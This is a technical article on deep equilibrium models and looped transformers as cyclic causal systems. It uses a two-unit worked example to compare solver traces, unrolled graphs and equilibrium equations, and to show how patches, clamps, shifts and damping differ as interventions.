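# Deep equilibrium models and implicit layers as cyclic causal systems

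## What it means for a network's output to be a fixed point

A neural network usually computes its output by passing an input through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) instead has one layer, and its hidden state is a set of numbers that this layer leaves unchanged, called a fixed point or equilibrium. A numerical solver searches for a fixed point, and the network computes its output from the state the solver finds.

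The difference matters to people who study how networks arrive at their answers. They change something inside a network and watch the output, divide the credit for an output among the network's parts, or look for the small subnetwork behind a particular behaviour. These methods were developed for networks in which computation runs one way, from input to output. In a DEQ, two units can each depend on the other, and the number of computation steps is a property of the solver rather than the network. Few papers have combined causal analysis with equilibrium models, so the background comes from two largely separate literatures.

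### From a repeated layer to an equation

A weight-tied layer is a layer that a network applies repeatedly with the same weights. If x is the input, z is the hidden state (a list with one number per unit) and f is the layer, each repetition computes a new state z(k+1) = f(z(k), x) from the old one. In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that in language models of this kind, each additional copy of the layer changed the state less, and the state seemed to settle. If it does, the final state z* satisfies z* = f(z*, x), and they proposed solving that equation directly instead of choosing a number of layers.

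Two units are enough to show what this involves. The following network is an invented one, small enough to check by hand:

z1 = x1 + 0.5 z2
z2 = x2 + 0.8 z1
y = z1 + z2

The last line is the readout, the part that turns the hidden state into an output. Set x1 = 3 and x2 = 0. Substituting the second equation into the first gives z1 = 3 + 0.4 z1, so z1 = 5, z2 = 4 and y = 9. These values satisfy both equations at once, and feeding them through the layer again returns them unchanged. Someone who did not want to do the algebra could start from zero and repeat the layer, updating both units together each time:

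| Repetition | z1 | z2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.36 | 7.56 |
| 5 | 4.68 | 3.36 | 8.04 |
| 6 | 4.68 | 3.744 | 8.424 |
| 10 | 4.949 | 3.959 | 8.908 |

A signal that travels once round the loop, from z1 to z2 and back, is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The trip takes two repetitions, so every two repetitions reduce the remaining error by 60%. The state never reaches the fixed point exactly, but enough repetitions will bring it as close as desired.

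In this example x1 enters the equation at every repetition. Engineers call this input injection, and an equilibrium model generally needs it. If the network used x1 only to set the starting state, the equations would become z1 = 0.5 z2 and z2 = 0.8 z1. Their only solution is zero, so the fixed point would be the same for every input. A trained model shows a milder form of this problem. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter equilibrium language model with and without repeated injection. With it, the solver converged for 99.7% of validation tokens (words or pieces of words). When the input-dependent signal served only as a starting point, 12.4% converged, and the model's predictions were much worse.

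Repetition is the simplest solver, but it is often slow. Bai and colleagues instead treated the problem as root-finding, where the goal is to find the z at which g(z) = f(z, x) − z is zero. Newton's method uses the derivatives of g to estimate where the zero lies. For a large network, those derivatives form an enormous matrix, and inverting it at every step takes too much computation, so Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which builds up an approximation to the inverse from the steps already taken. On the two-unit example, with full-length steps and the same initial approximation that they used, Broyden's method goes from zero to (3, 0), then to (3, 2.4), and then exactly to the fixed point, (5, 4). Its first two steps are the same as those of repetition. By the third step, its approximation is good enough to reach the fixed point, while repetition reaches only (4.2, 2.4).

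Anderson acceleration is a third option. It keeps a few recent states and mixes them with weights that sum to one, chosen to make the mixed residual (the amount by which the layer still changes the state) as small as possible. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) reports that practitioners have gradually moved from Broyden's method towards Anderson's for reasons of compute and performance. Each solver stops when the residual falls below a chosen tolerance or when it reaches a step limit, so a DEQ's output in practice is an approximate fixed point.

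Geng and Kolter (2023), in *TorchDEQ*, a software library for these models, present the separation between a network's definition and its solver as an advantage of the approach. The layer, the injection function and the readout define the output, and the solver computes it. An engineer can replace the solver without retraining, provided the old and new solvers find the same fixed point. They may not, because a layer can have several fixed points or none, and the conditions that rule this out become important once somebody intervenes on the equations. Training does not need the solver's intermediate steps either, because implicit differentiation obtains the gradient from the fixed point alone.

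DEQs belong to a wider family of implicit layers, whose outputs are solutions to equations rather than the results of a set sequence of operations. An optimisation layer returns the solution of an optimisation problem that its input specifies. A neural differential equation returns the state that a learned differential equation reaches after a given time, so its definition includes the whole trajectory, while a DEQ's definition includes only the endpoint.

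The original results are now mainly of historical interest. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the DEQ in *Deep Equilibrium Models* reached a perplexity of 24.2 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). A 16-layer transformer of similar size, the standard design for language models, reached 24.3. The DEQ used 2.7 gigabytes of training memory, compared with 8.5 for the transformer. But it took nearly three times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer, and the solver needed more steps as training went on. For some years, the memory savings did not justify the extra time for training large language models.

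### Causal models, patching, attribution and circuits

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, each of which assigns a value to one variable. The equation z2 = x2 + 0.8 z1 means that z1 and x2 set the value of z2. Rearranging it to solve for z1 is valid algebra, but the result makes a different causal claim. The model's graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. Introductory treatments assume that this graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. The variables can then be computed one after another, and the equations have exactly one solution. An ordinary feedforward network satisfies this assumption because its units can be computed layer by layer. The two-unit example does not, because z1 and z2 each have an arrow to the other.

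An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. In Judea Pearl's standard notation, do(z2 = c) replaces the equation for z2 with z2 = c. In an acyclic graph, variables downstream of z2 may then change, but those upstream keep their old values. In a loop, each unit is both upstream and downstream of the others, so any of them may change. The altered equations may also have no solution, which cannot happen in an acyclic graph.

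Activation patching is the most common intervention in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, such as a sentence and a slightly altered copy, and saves the value of some unit from the first run. The researcher then reruns the second input with that unit overwritten by the saved value. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the unit carries information that matters to the difference between the two sentences. This procedure relies on a unit having one value per run at each position in the text, and on the network computing everything after it once. Under a solver, a unit has a new value at every step. In the table above, z1 is 3, then 4.2, then 4.68, so a researcher who wants to patch "the value of z1" has to decide which of these to overwrite, or whether to overwrite all of them.

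Attribution divides the output, or a change in it, among inputs or internal units. Many methods trace contributions backwards through the network, multiplying the connection strengths along each path and adding the results. An acyclic graph has a finite number of paths, so the tracing ends at the inputs. In the example, the input x1 contributes 3 to z1 directly, 1.2 after one trip round the loop, 0.48 after two, and so on. These contributions add up to 5, the correct total, but there are infinitely many of them, and the sum converges only because the loop weakens the signal on every trip.

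A circuit is a part of the network's graph that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase. To find one, they typically disable or patch connections one by one and keep those whose loss damages the behaviour, which leaves a smaller graph that a reader can follow from input to output. This method assumes a finite graph with a beginning and an end, in which each connection is used once per run. A weight-tied layer uses the same connection at every repetition, and its effect may differ between early and late repetitions. Giving every repetition its own copy of each unit produces an unrolled graph that meets these assumptions, but its size depends on how many iterations the solver ran.

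### The return of equilibrium training

DEQs have advanced since 2019, so this is more than a narrow technical puzzle. In 2026 several groups returned to training networks towards fixed points, and their results make the models worth explaining.

In language modelling, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad changed the starting point of the search. Their Attractor Models first run an ordinary transformer, the backbone, whose output vector could already be used to predict the next word. A smaller weight-tied module then refines that vector until it stops changing. At 770 million parameters, the model reached a validation perplexity of 12.09, against 13.08 for a transformer of the same size and 12.49 for Parcae, a looped language model that repeats a block of layers without solving for an equilibrium. Results were mixed against a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text, although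 the abstract claims that the Attractor Model outperforms it. The larger transformer had a lower validation perplexity, 11.95, and was slightly ahead on one of the two benchmark suites, while the Attractor Model led on the other suite and on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also found that the backbone's proposal moved towards the fixed point during training, until the solver barely changed it. Trained models performed best after a single refinement step, and removing the solver altogether reduced performance only slightly. Such models can therefore run faster, but studying the loop may explain less of what they do, because most of the computation at run time may happen in the feedforward part, where the usual methods already apply. The loop would then matter mainly for how it shaped the backbone during training.

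*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) reports that a weight-tied model solved 99.8% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard 9 × 9 grids on which a single wrong cell counts as failure. A 64-layer feedforward network solved 2.6%. Training used at most 16 iterations, but accuracy at test time kept improving past 1,000. The 99.8% figure also relied on restarting from many random states and selecting among the results by how well they had converged. Across these runs, smaller residuals were associated with lower error rates. The paper uses "attractor" more broadly than "fixed point", to mean any stable region that draws nearby states in, including one inside which the state keeps moving.

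*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović et al., 2026) uses convergence as the signal to stop. Its model repeats a transformer block until the relative residual falls below a threshold, so harder puzzles get more repetitions. For some inputs, the state circled the fixed point without reaching it. The researchers therefore damped the updates, so that the state moved only part of the way to its new value at each step. Damping changes the path but not the fixed points. With 7 million parameters, the model solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles without random restarts. On a task that requires tracking a running sequence of permutations, a model trained on sequences of length 32 reached 98.1% accuracy at length 128.

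The same paper gives some reason for caution about the Attractor Model's puzzle scores. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad reported 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme for a version with 27 million parameters, but Movahedi and colleagues got 71.4% when they tried to reproduce it. Their re-run of another published model, the Tiny Recursive Model, came within about two points of its reported score on the same benchmark, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation for the twenty-point gap. The lower figure would still be far above the score of a feedforward network of any depth tested, but it would not beat the best looped models that stop short of an equilibrium.

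Some of this work comes from predictive coding rather than transformers. Predictive coding is a brain-inspired way of training networks in which each unit holds both a value and an error, and the network settles by reducing the total squared error. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) joined the ends of a short chain of such layers to form a ring and proved that its resting state coincides with the fixed point of a corresponding DEQ. One version solved 99.3% of a test set named Sudoku-hard. Their model is of particular interest here because the loop is visible in its graph without folding up a stack of repeated layers.

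At larger scale, the motive for seeking a fixed point is often to save memory. A language model normally stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for every earlier token, and a looped model stores a set for every repetition as well. If the state has settled, the last set can replace the others. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters to settle in this way. With a cache one third the size, their largest model matched the average benchmark score of a model trained at a fixed number of loops and using its full cache. Restricting the fixed-loop model to the smaller cache cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 50.6% to 21.2%. The paper also reports that researchers disagree about whether looped language models should aim for fixed points at all, and whether trained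 models reach them has to be measured.

Fixed-point layers also have more specialised uses. *Equilibrium Language Models* replaces groups of layers in an existing transformer with a small fixed-point network so that the model fits on devices with little memory. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) uses fixed-point layers in models that generate data by filling in masked parts over many rounds, and reuses earlier solutions as starting points.

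Commercial developers have started looping layers, but as far as outsiders can tell, they don't run the loop to equilibrium. According to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, the Chinese company Z.ai built its flagship GLM-5.4 by running a block of 28 layers twice. The evidence that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped is weaker. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses the looped design under the heading of architecture rumours. A Chinese edition of that article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, traces the report to The Information, a technology news site. It also includes a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that the computation graphs of current frontier models, including Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4's.

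Running a block twice only makes a network a looped transformer. *ParaTTT* (2026), a paper on a related way of adding computation, distinguishes looped models from fixed-point models by how their output is defined. In a looped model, the number of loops is part of the computation, so adding a third pass gives a different model. A fixed-point model's output is defined by the equilibrium, and extra passes at that point change nothing. The two models need different causal graphs even when they share every weight and produce nearly the same text.

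## The solver's steps or the equations at rest: choosing the causal model

A causal model of a deep equilibrium model can use any of three plausible sets of variables. The two-unit network from the previous section is enough to compare them. Its equations are z1 = x1 + 0.5 z2 and z2 = x2 + 0.8 z1, and its output is y = z1 + z2. With x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, its equilibrium is (z1, z2) = (5, 4).

### Three models of one network

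The solver trace contains every number the solver computed, including the states it visited, the residuals at those states, and working quantities such as Broyden's approximate inverse or Anderson's mixing weights. Each number depends only on numbers computed before it, so the trace's causal graph has no loops. The graph describes a single run, and a different solver or a tighter tolerance produces a different graph.

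The unrolled graph omits the solver and has a separate copy of each unit for every repetition of the layer. Arrows run from z2(k) to z1(k+1), from z1(k) to z2(k+1), and from the inputs to every copy. Researchers who study causes in changing systems use the same construction. In *Dynamic Causal Bayesian Optimization*, Aglietti, González and colleagues (2021) use separate variables for an economy's inflation, growth and unemployment at each time step and join the steps into one acyclic graph.

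The equilibrium equations have one variable per unit and no iteration index. For this network, their graph has arrows from z1 to z2 and from z2 back to z1.

If the solver simply repeats the layer, its trace and the unrolled graph hold the same states. With Broyden's method, they first differ at the third step. Before that step, the solver is at (3, 2.4), where unit 2 already satisfies its equation, since 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Applying the layer again would leave unit 2 unchanged and raise unit 1 to 4.2. Broyden's method instead moves to (5, 4), which raises unit 2 by 1.6. Unit 2 changes because the solver uses an estimate of the layer's derivatives, built from the two earlier steps, to cancel the residual in unit 1. That residual depends on x1, so the trace contains a direct dependence of unit 2 on x1 that the layer does not have.

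Anderson acceleration departs even sooner. From the states (0, 0) and (3, 0), the layer produces (3, 0) and (3, 2.4). The mixing weights that minimise the combined residual are about 0.39 and 0.61, so the next state is (3, 1.46), although the layer produced only 0 and 2.4 for unit 2. In a large network, the mixed state may be one the layer could not output. Many layers end with a normalisation step that gives every output vector the same length, and a weighted mix of two different vectors of equal length has a different length unless one of the weights is zero.

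These methods run the layer at every step, but on states that the solver computes. A researcher who patches the visited states or looks for features in them, as if they were successive layer activations, is partly studying the solver. Only the final state avoids this problem, because the layer returns a fixed point unchanged, so the solver's final state is also a layer activation, up to the solver's tolerance.

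### Whether a cause has to come first

The case for using the executed trace as the causal model is that a computer performs a finite list of operations in order, a cause precedes its effect, and a researcher can change only what the machine does. Units 1 and 2 cannot cause each other, because each would have to come before the other. On this view, only an acyclic record of operations describes causes, and the equilibrium equations describe a condition that the final numbers happen to meet.

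Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, point out that the order of events is not enough to identify causes, because an earlier and a later event may share a cause. This answers the general form of the argument above, which holds that finding causes amounts to finding the order of events. In the unrolled network, for example, z1 is 3 after one repetition and still 3 after two, but the second value does not depend on the first. It depends on x1 and z2, and z1 is 3 both times because x1 is 3.

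Their other reply, which matters more for equilibrium models, is that a variable can stand for the value at which a quantity comes to rest rather than a measurement at some instant. An arrow then means that holding one quantity at a new value changes where another comes to rest. This description leaves out the order of events, so a loop can mean that two quantities each affect where the other comes to rest.

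Mooij and colleagues illustrate this with masses joined by springs between two walls, with friction to bring them to rest. Suppose there are two masses and three identical springs, with the walls at positions 0 and 3. Each mass settles midway between its neighbours, so the masses rest at 1 and 2. If the second mass is pinned at 2.4, the first settles at 1.2. If the first is pinned at 1.2 instead, the second settles at 2.1. Each mass therefore affects the other, because pinning either one changes where the other settles. More friction would change how long the masses keep moving, but not where they stop.

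The same experiment works on a DEQ. A programmer can edit the function that the solver receives so that it always returns 2 for unit 2, and run the solver until it converges. The altered equations have one solution, (4, 2), so any solver that converges reaches it and gives y = 6. This weakens the objection that no processor ever executes the equilibrium equations, because the intervention changes code that does run, and the altered equations determine its result.

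The objection still partly holds when the solver stops early. The output then depends on the path and the stopping rule, so an explanation has to include both. The trace is also the right model for questions about the solver itself, such as why one input took forty steps and another took six. Mooij and colleagues note that moving to equations at rest discards information about how fast the system converges.

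### Labelled equations

For equations at rest to predict the effects of interventions, they need one piece of information that ordinary algebra throws away. Mooij and colleagues show where it comes from by starting with dynamics, a set of differential equations that each give the rate at which one variable changes. A continuous-time relative of the two-unit network, in which each unit drifts towards the value the layer would assign it, is:

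rate of change of z1 = 3 + 0.5 z2 − z1
rate of change of z2 = 0.8 z1 − z2

Their interventions are clamps, which are applied from the start and never removed. To clamp z2 at c, they add a restoring term κ(c − z2) to the second line. This term pushes z2 back toward c whenever it deviates. As κ grows without limit, the term dominates the others in that line and z2 stays at c.

At rest both rates are zero, which leaves two equations:

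(1) 0 = 3 + 0.5 z2 − z1
(2) 0 = 0.8 z1 − z2

Each equation is labelled with the unit whose rate it came from. Clamping unit 2 means replacing the equation labelled 2 with 0 = z2 − c and leaving the other unchanged. Mooij and colleagues prove that intervening on the dynamics and then deriving the rest equations gives the same result as deriving the rest equations first and then replacing the labelled one. If the clamped system settles at the same state from every starting point, that state is the solution of the altered equations. Finally, solving each original equation for its own variable gives back z1 = 3 + 0.5 z2 and z2 = 0.8 z1, a structural causal model with a loop. This step requires each equation to have exactly one solution for its own variable once the others have values, a form of unique solvability.

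Requiring the system to settle excludes some systems that have a resting state. In a standard model of rabbits and wolves, both species survive in the resting state, but populations that start elsewhere cycle around it forever. Solving the rest equations correctly identifies this state, even though those populations never reach it.

We cannot predict the effect of clamping a unit from the equations without knowing which equation belongs to which unit. The table below shows three ways to write the two-unit network. All three have the same resting state for every input, but they assign their equations to the units differently.

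| Equation for z1 | Equation for z2 | y at rest | y after clamping z2 at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = x1 + 0.5 z2 | z2 = x2 + 0.8 z1 | 9 | 6 |
| z1 = (z2 − x2) / 0.8 | z2 = 2 (z1 − x1) | 9 | 4.5 |
| z1 = (x1 + 0.5 x2) / 0.6 | z2 = (x2 + 0.8 x1) / 0.6 | 9 | 7 |

The second row swaps the labels, so the clamp removes a different constraint. The third row solves the system in advance, making each unit a function of the inputs alone, so clamping one unit has no effect on the other. The three differ in what happens when one unit is clamped, but no amount of data on inputs, outputs and resting states would tell them apart.

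In a DEQ, the architecture determines the labels. Output i of the layer sets unit i, so equation i belongs to unit i. Root-finding does not require these labels, because g(z) = 0 has the same roots whatever the order of its equations. A researcher who starts from "the network solves g(z) = 0" therefore has to take the labels from the layer.

### A test case: damping

The damped updates that Movahedi and colleagues used replace the layer's output f(z, x) with (1 − α)z + αf(z, x), so each iteration moves the state a fraction α of the way from z to f(z, x). Damping can make a diverging iteration converge. For example, a single unit with the layer f(z) = 3 − 2z has a fixed point at 1, but iterating from zero gives 3, then −3, then 9. With α = 0.5, the iteration gives 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125, and converges to 1.

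The damped network is at rest when z = (1 − α)z + αf(z, x). Subtracting (1 − α)z from both sides and dividing by α gives z = f(z, x), so the damped and undamped networks have the same fixed points. Whether they are also the same causal model is a separate question that elementary algebra can answer.

The damped and undamped iterations have different unrolled graphs. Damping adds an arrow from each unit to its own copy at the next step and changes the intermediate values. With α = 0.5, the first two states of the two-unit network are (1.5, 0) and (2.25, 0.6) instead of (3, 0) and (3, 2.4).

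The damped and undamped equilibrium equations give the same result under every clamp. Setting z_i = c replaces unit i's equation in both versions, and each remaining damped equation reduces to its undamped form. If a researcher instead fixed the layer's output for unit i at c and left the damping in place, the unit would approach c gradually and the network would come to rest in the same state.

The two causal models give different results when a constant b is added. Adding b to the whole damped update gives z_i = (1 − α)z_i + αf_i(z, x) + b, which rearranges to z_i = f_i(z, x) + b/α. The unit keeps a share 1 − α of its previous value, so each repetition adds another b to what remains of the earlier ones. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives the one-variable version: a state that keeps a fraction a of itself and gains c on every pass settles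 at c/(1 − a). With c = 2, that is 4 when a is 0.5 and 20 when a is 0.9.

| Change to unit i | Undamped network at rest | Damped network at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp at c | z_i = c | z_i = c |
| Add b to the layer's output | z_i = f_i + b | z_i = f_i + b |
| Add b to the whole update | z_i = f_i + b | z_i = f_i + b/α |
| Multiply the whole update by s | z_i = s f_i | z_i = sα f_i / (1 − s + sα) |

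In the two-unit network, adding 0.6 to unit 1's equation raises y from 9 to 10.8, while adding 0.6 to the whole damped update, with α = 0.5, raises it to 12.6. Damping also changes the result of partial ablation, in which a researcher multiplies a unit by a factor s to see how much the network relies on it. Halving the whole update (s = 0.5) leaves the undamped unit at half its layer output and the damped one at a third. The two agree only at s = 0, which clamps the unit to zero with or without damping.

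Mooij and colleagues prove their results only for clamps, and they note that one structural causal model corresponds to many sets of labelled equations. For example, z = h can be written as 0 = h − z or 0 = h³ − z³. A clamp has the same effect on both, but adding b to the right-hand side gives z = h + b in the first case and z = ∛(h³ + b) in the second, and the second shift is not a rescaled version of the first. Clamps can therefore be compared across different ways of writing a network, whereas comparing shifts requires a convention for where to add the constant. The natural convention adds it to the layer's own output, so that z_i = f_i(z, x) + b. Under this convention, steering a model by adding a vector after every damped update with α = 0.1 is equivalent to adding a vector ten times as long.

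### Do trained models come to rest?

All of this assumes that the network settles to a fixed point. A DEQ's solver checks the residual on every run, but most looped language models stop after a set number of passes, so researchers have to measure separately whether they were near a fixed point. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) did this for four models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They gave each model 256 mathematics problems from GSM8K and ran its loop for 128 passes, far more than in training. They treated the state after the last pass as an approximate fixed point and measured how far each layer's output was from it on every earlier pass.

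| Model | Layers in the loop | Typical passes in training | Input injected on every pass | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |

Huginn and Parcae were trained with loops from the start, while the retrofitted Llama is an ordinary language model whose middle layers were later converted into a loop. The states of all three nearly stopped changing within a few passes. Ouro's state kept drifting even though its steps became small, so relying on the residual alone can mislead. Steps can shrink while the state still travels a long way, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit although its terms approach zero.

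A loop with several layers settles when the state follows the same closed path on every pass, even though it still changes from layer to layer. Suppose the state X entering the first layer comes back unchanged after a full pass. The first layer turns X into some Y, and the remaining layers turn Y back into X, so the next pass produces Y again at the same place. Blayney and colleagues prove in this way that every layer in the cycle has its own fixed point, and the fixed points generally differ. This justifies a causal model with one set of variables per layer and arrows running round the cycle. The output of layer 3 then has a single value at rest, so a researcher can clamp it without specifying a pass.

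Huginn's developers had noticed that some tokens' states orbit or slide steadily instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues counted these tokens across the whole GSM8K test set and found that they made up about 0.02% of all tokens, although 0.76% of problems contained at least one. With a long system prompt that gave the model a persona, the shares rose to 0.14% and 2.81%. The researchers chose the detection thresholds by inspecting trajectories, so the exact rates are uncertain, but such tokens stayed rare under the other settings they tried.

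In the table, input injection seems to separate the models that settle from Ouro, which does not, but Ouro also differs from the others in its normalisation, long loop and few training passes. To isolate the effect of architecture, Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised 12-layer models with each normalisation scheme, with and without injection. Every version without injection was unstable. Adding injection stabilised most of them, but not the one with Ouro's normalisation. One version without injection appeared to converge when they measured only the direction of its state vector, because the vector was growing without limit and each new contribution barely turned it.

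Part of the explanation is how much of the old state each pass keeps. In a plain residual network, each layer adds its contribution to the old state, so the linear part of the update multiplies the state by 1 and does not shrink errors. The projection that mixes the injected input with the state usually starts with a factor below 1. In the trained retrofitted models, this factor was between 0.45 and 0.52, measured as the spectral radius (the long-run growth rate of a repeated linear map). This argument covers only the linear part of the update, and it does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the state itself.

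The best evidence that the carried-over share matters comes from a controlled experiment by Blayney and colleagues. They trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with at most 16 passes, using a single number to set each version's share, from 0.25 to 1.0. They then ran the models for up to 128 passes. The state stayed bounded and predictions held steady at a share of 0.25, but at 1.0 the state kept growing and perplexity rose beyond the trained depth.

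The same models provide evidence on whether a layer plays the same role on every pass. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens, and found that each pass tends to repeat the profile that an ordinary transformer shows once over its whole depth. The correlation with a comparable feedforward model was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. Huginn's was −0.24, which they attribute to normalisation that suppresses the very large activations behind the usual pattern. In models that settle, each layer's profile stays fixed however long the loop runs, so it is reasonable to treat the layer as one causal component. Ouro's profiles are similar over its first several passes but drift later, so treating each of its layers as one component would be a rough approximation at its trained depth and wrong beyond it.

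### A shared cache as a test

A language model has a separate state for every token, and these states take different numbers of passes to settle. In the study of looped models and caching described earlier, Huang and colleagues counted a token as converged once each further pass changed its state by less than 2%. In a small model trained with an average of five passes, nearly all tokens converged within 32 passes, but the number they needed varied widely. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and position in the text predicted the number of passes only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.14). Over a longer run, the median token needed seven passes, more than the five the model normally runs.

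Tokens attend to one another through the key-value cache. In training, a token on its second pass attends to the keys and values that earlier tokens stored on their second pass. If the model keeps only the final cache, that token instead attends to those stored on their last pass. In the unrolled graph, this is a substantial intervention because it replaces arrows from one set of variables with arrows from another. In the equilibrium model, the two sets are the same variables, so the change should have no effect. Sharing the final cache is therefore a practical test of which causal model fits, although Huang and colleagues present it as a way to save memory.

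Their 1.6-billion-parameter models gave different answers depending on how many passes they had seen in training. GSM8K accuracy at five passes was:

| Passes in training | Full cache | Final cache only |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Random, averaging five | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Random with learned probabilities, averaging five | 50.3% | 47.9% |

The equilibrium description fails badly for the model that always ran five passes and holds approximately for the other two. The test is coarse, because two different internal processes could produce equal accuracy, but a 29-point drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the model having reached equilibrium.

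The fixed-depth model fails even though it usually has a fixed point. Huang and colleagues ran smaller versions of both models on 304 passages for up to 1,024 passes, with a much stricter convergence test. The fixed-depth model converged on 206 passages and the random-depth model on 191. The text before the final token typically needed more than a hundred passes to settle. When they froze that text after it had converged, the final token reached the same fixed point as in a joint run, as their theory predicts for updates that shrink differences between states. When they froze it after five passes, the final token's fixed point moved by a median of 27% in the fixed-depth model and 3.3% in the random-depth one. Only the random-depth model is therefore near its fixed point when it produces an answer. For the fixed-depth model, the five-pass unrolled graph is the right causal model, regardless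 of what its loop would do if run longer.

Models can also learn this behaviour without random depth. Huang and colleagues also trained small models at exactly five passes but computed the weight updates from the last two passes alone. Running such a model for 64 passes raised its perplexity by about 2%, compared with more than 25% under ordinary training, and sharing the final cache raised it by at most 3% instead of 21%. They attribute this to the earlier passes no longer receiving credit for doing something special, which favours states that further passes leave unchanged. The model was somewhat worse at five passes, with a perplexity of 22.3 against 20.6, and the method failed altogether without input injection.

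### Should looped models have fixed points?

Some developers use a small, fixed number of passes, as in Ouro, without regard to where the loop would end up if it continued. Others train the loop to converge and run more passes.

The second camp can cite memory savings and safer behaviour at unfamiliar depths. Blayney and colleagues note that in published tests, Ouro gets worse when it runs past its trained depth, while Huginn holds steady or improves. A settled model also helps interpretability, because each unit has only one value to explain.

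The first camp's best argument is that a network with a fixed budget can use each pass for a different job, which is impossible at a fixed point. Results from Huang and colleagues offer some support. With its full cache, the model that always ran five passes had a perplexity of 3.51 and scored 50.6% on GSM8K, against 3.58 and 44.1% for the random-depth model. Learned probabilities improved the latter figures to 3.54 and 50.3%, so settling seems to reduce performance only slightly at this scale. However, they trained only one model per configuration, so these differences could partly be chance.

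Buehlmaier found a starker case in a very small looped transformer, which had to copy information through several steps in a fixed number of passes. Training made its fixed point more stable, but the model answered correctly only within a few passes of its trained depth, and its answers became wrong as the state approached that point. A DEQ trained on the same task could not have learned this solution, because it reads its answer from the fixed point. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling to a fixed point helps or limits reasoning in large models.

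For a network like Buehlmaier's, the equilibrium equations would correctly predict how a clamp moves the resting state, but that prediction would not help explain the network's answer. Before choosing the equilibrium model, a researcher therefore has to check that the network converges and that it still gives its answer at equilibrium.

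## Patches, clamps and shifts: three kinds of intervention

If a network passes both checks, a researcher can use its equilibrium equations to predict the effect of an intervention, but still has to specify which intervention. "Add 5 to unit 1" can mean at least three things. When x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, the two-unit network settles at (5, 4) with output y = 9. After the intervention, y is 9, 18 or 24, depending on which of the three is meant.

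### Adding 5 to unit 1

A one-time patch overwrites a unit's value at one repetition k of the loop, setting z_i(k) = c. Every later state follows the usual rule, z(k+1) = f(z(k), x). This is activation patching applied to a loop. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026), which treats a transformer's depth as time, writes a patch as a push that is nonzero at only one depth and one token.

A clamp, written do(z_i = c), replaces the unit's equation with z_i = c and so holds the unit at c through every repetition.

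A shift keeps a unit's equation and adds a constant b to it, so z_i = f_i(z, x) + b at every repetition. The unit still responds to the units it depends on.

In the unrolled graph, a patch changes one copy of the unit, while a clamp or a shift changes the equation of every copy. A patch has no counterpart in the equilibrium equations, because it leaves them all unchanged and alters only the state from which the loop continues.

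Suppose the network is at rest, with c = 10 for the patch and the clamp and b = 5 for the shift. Each of them first brings the network to (10, 4), where y = 14. Repeating the layer from there gives these outputs:

| Repetitions after the change | y after the patch | y under the clamp | y under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 18 | 21.6 |
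| 4 | 9.8 | 18 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 9.32 | 18 | 23.36 |
| At rest | 9 | 18 | 24 |

After the patch, the next update uses the 10 to compute unit 2, which rises to 8. The same update computes unit 1 from x1 and the old value of unit 2, so unit 1 returns to 5. The disturbance then alternates between the units and shrinks to 40% of its size with each round trip, so the deviation in y goes from 5 to 2 to 0.8. Overwriting both units would only make the state start further from the fixed point before returning to it, because the equations still have the same single solution. A patch could have a lasting effect if the layer had a second fixed point and the patch sent the state there.

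The clamp cuts the loop, so unit 2's rise to 8 cannot affect unit 1. Unit 2 stays at 8, and y therefore gains 5 from unit 1 and 4 from unit 2.

Under the shift, the loop stays intact and amplifies the added 5. Unit 2 rises by 4, which adds 2 to unit 1, which raises unit 2 by another 1.6, and so on. Unit 1 ends up 5/(1 − 0.4) = 8.33 higher, at 13.33, and unit 2 at 10.67.

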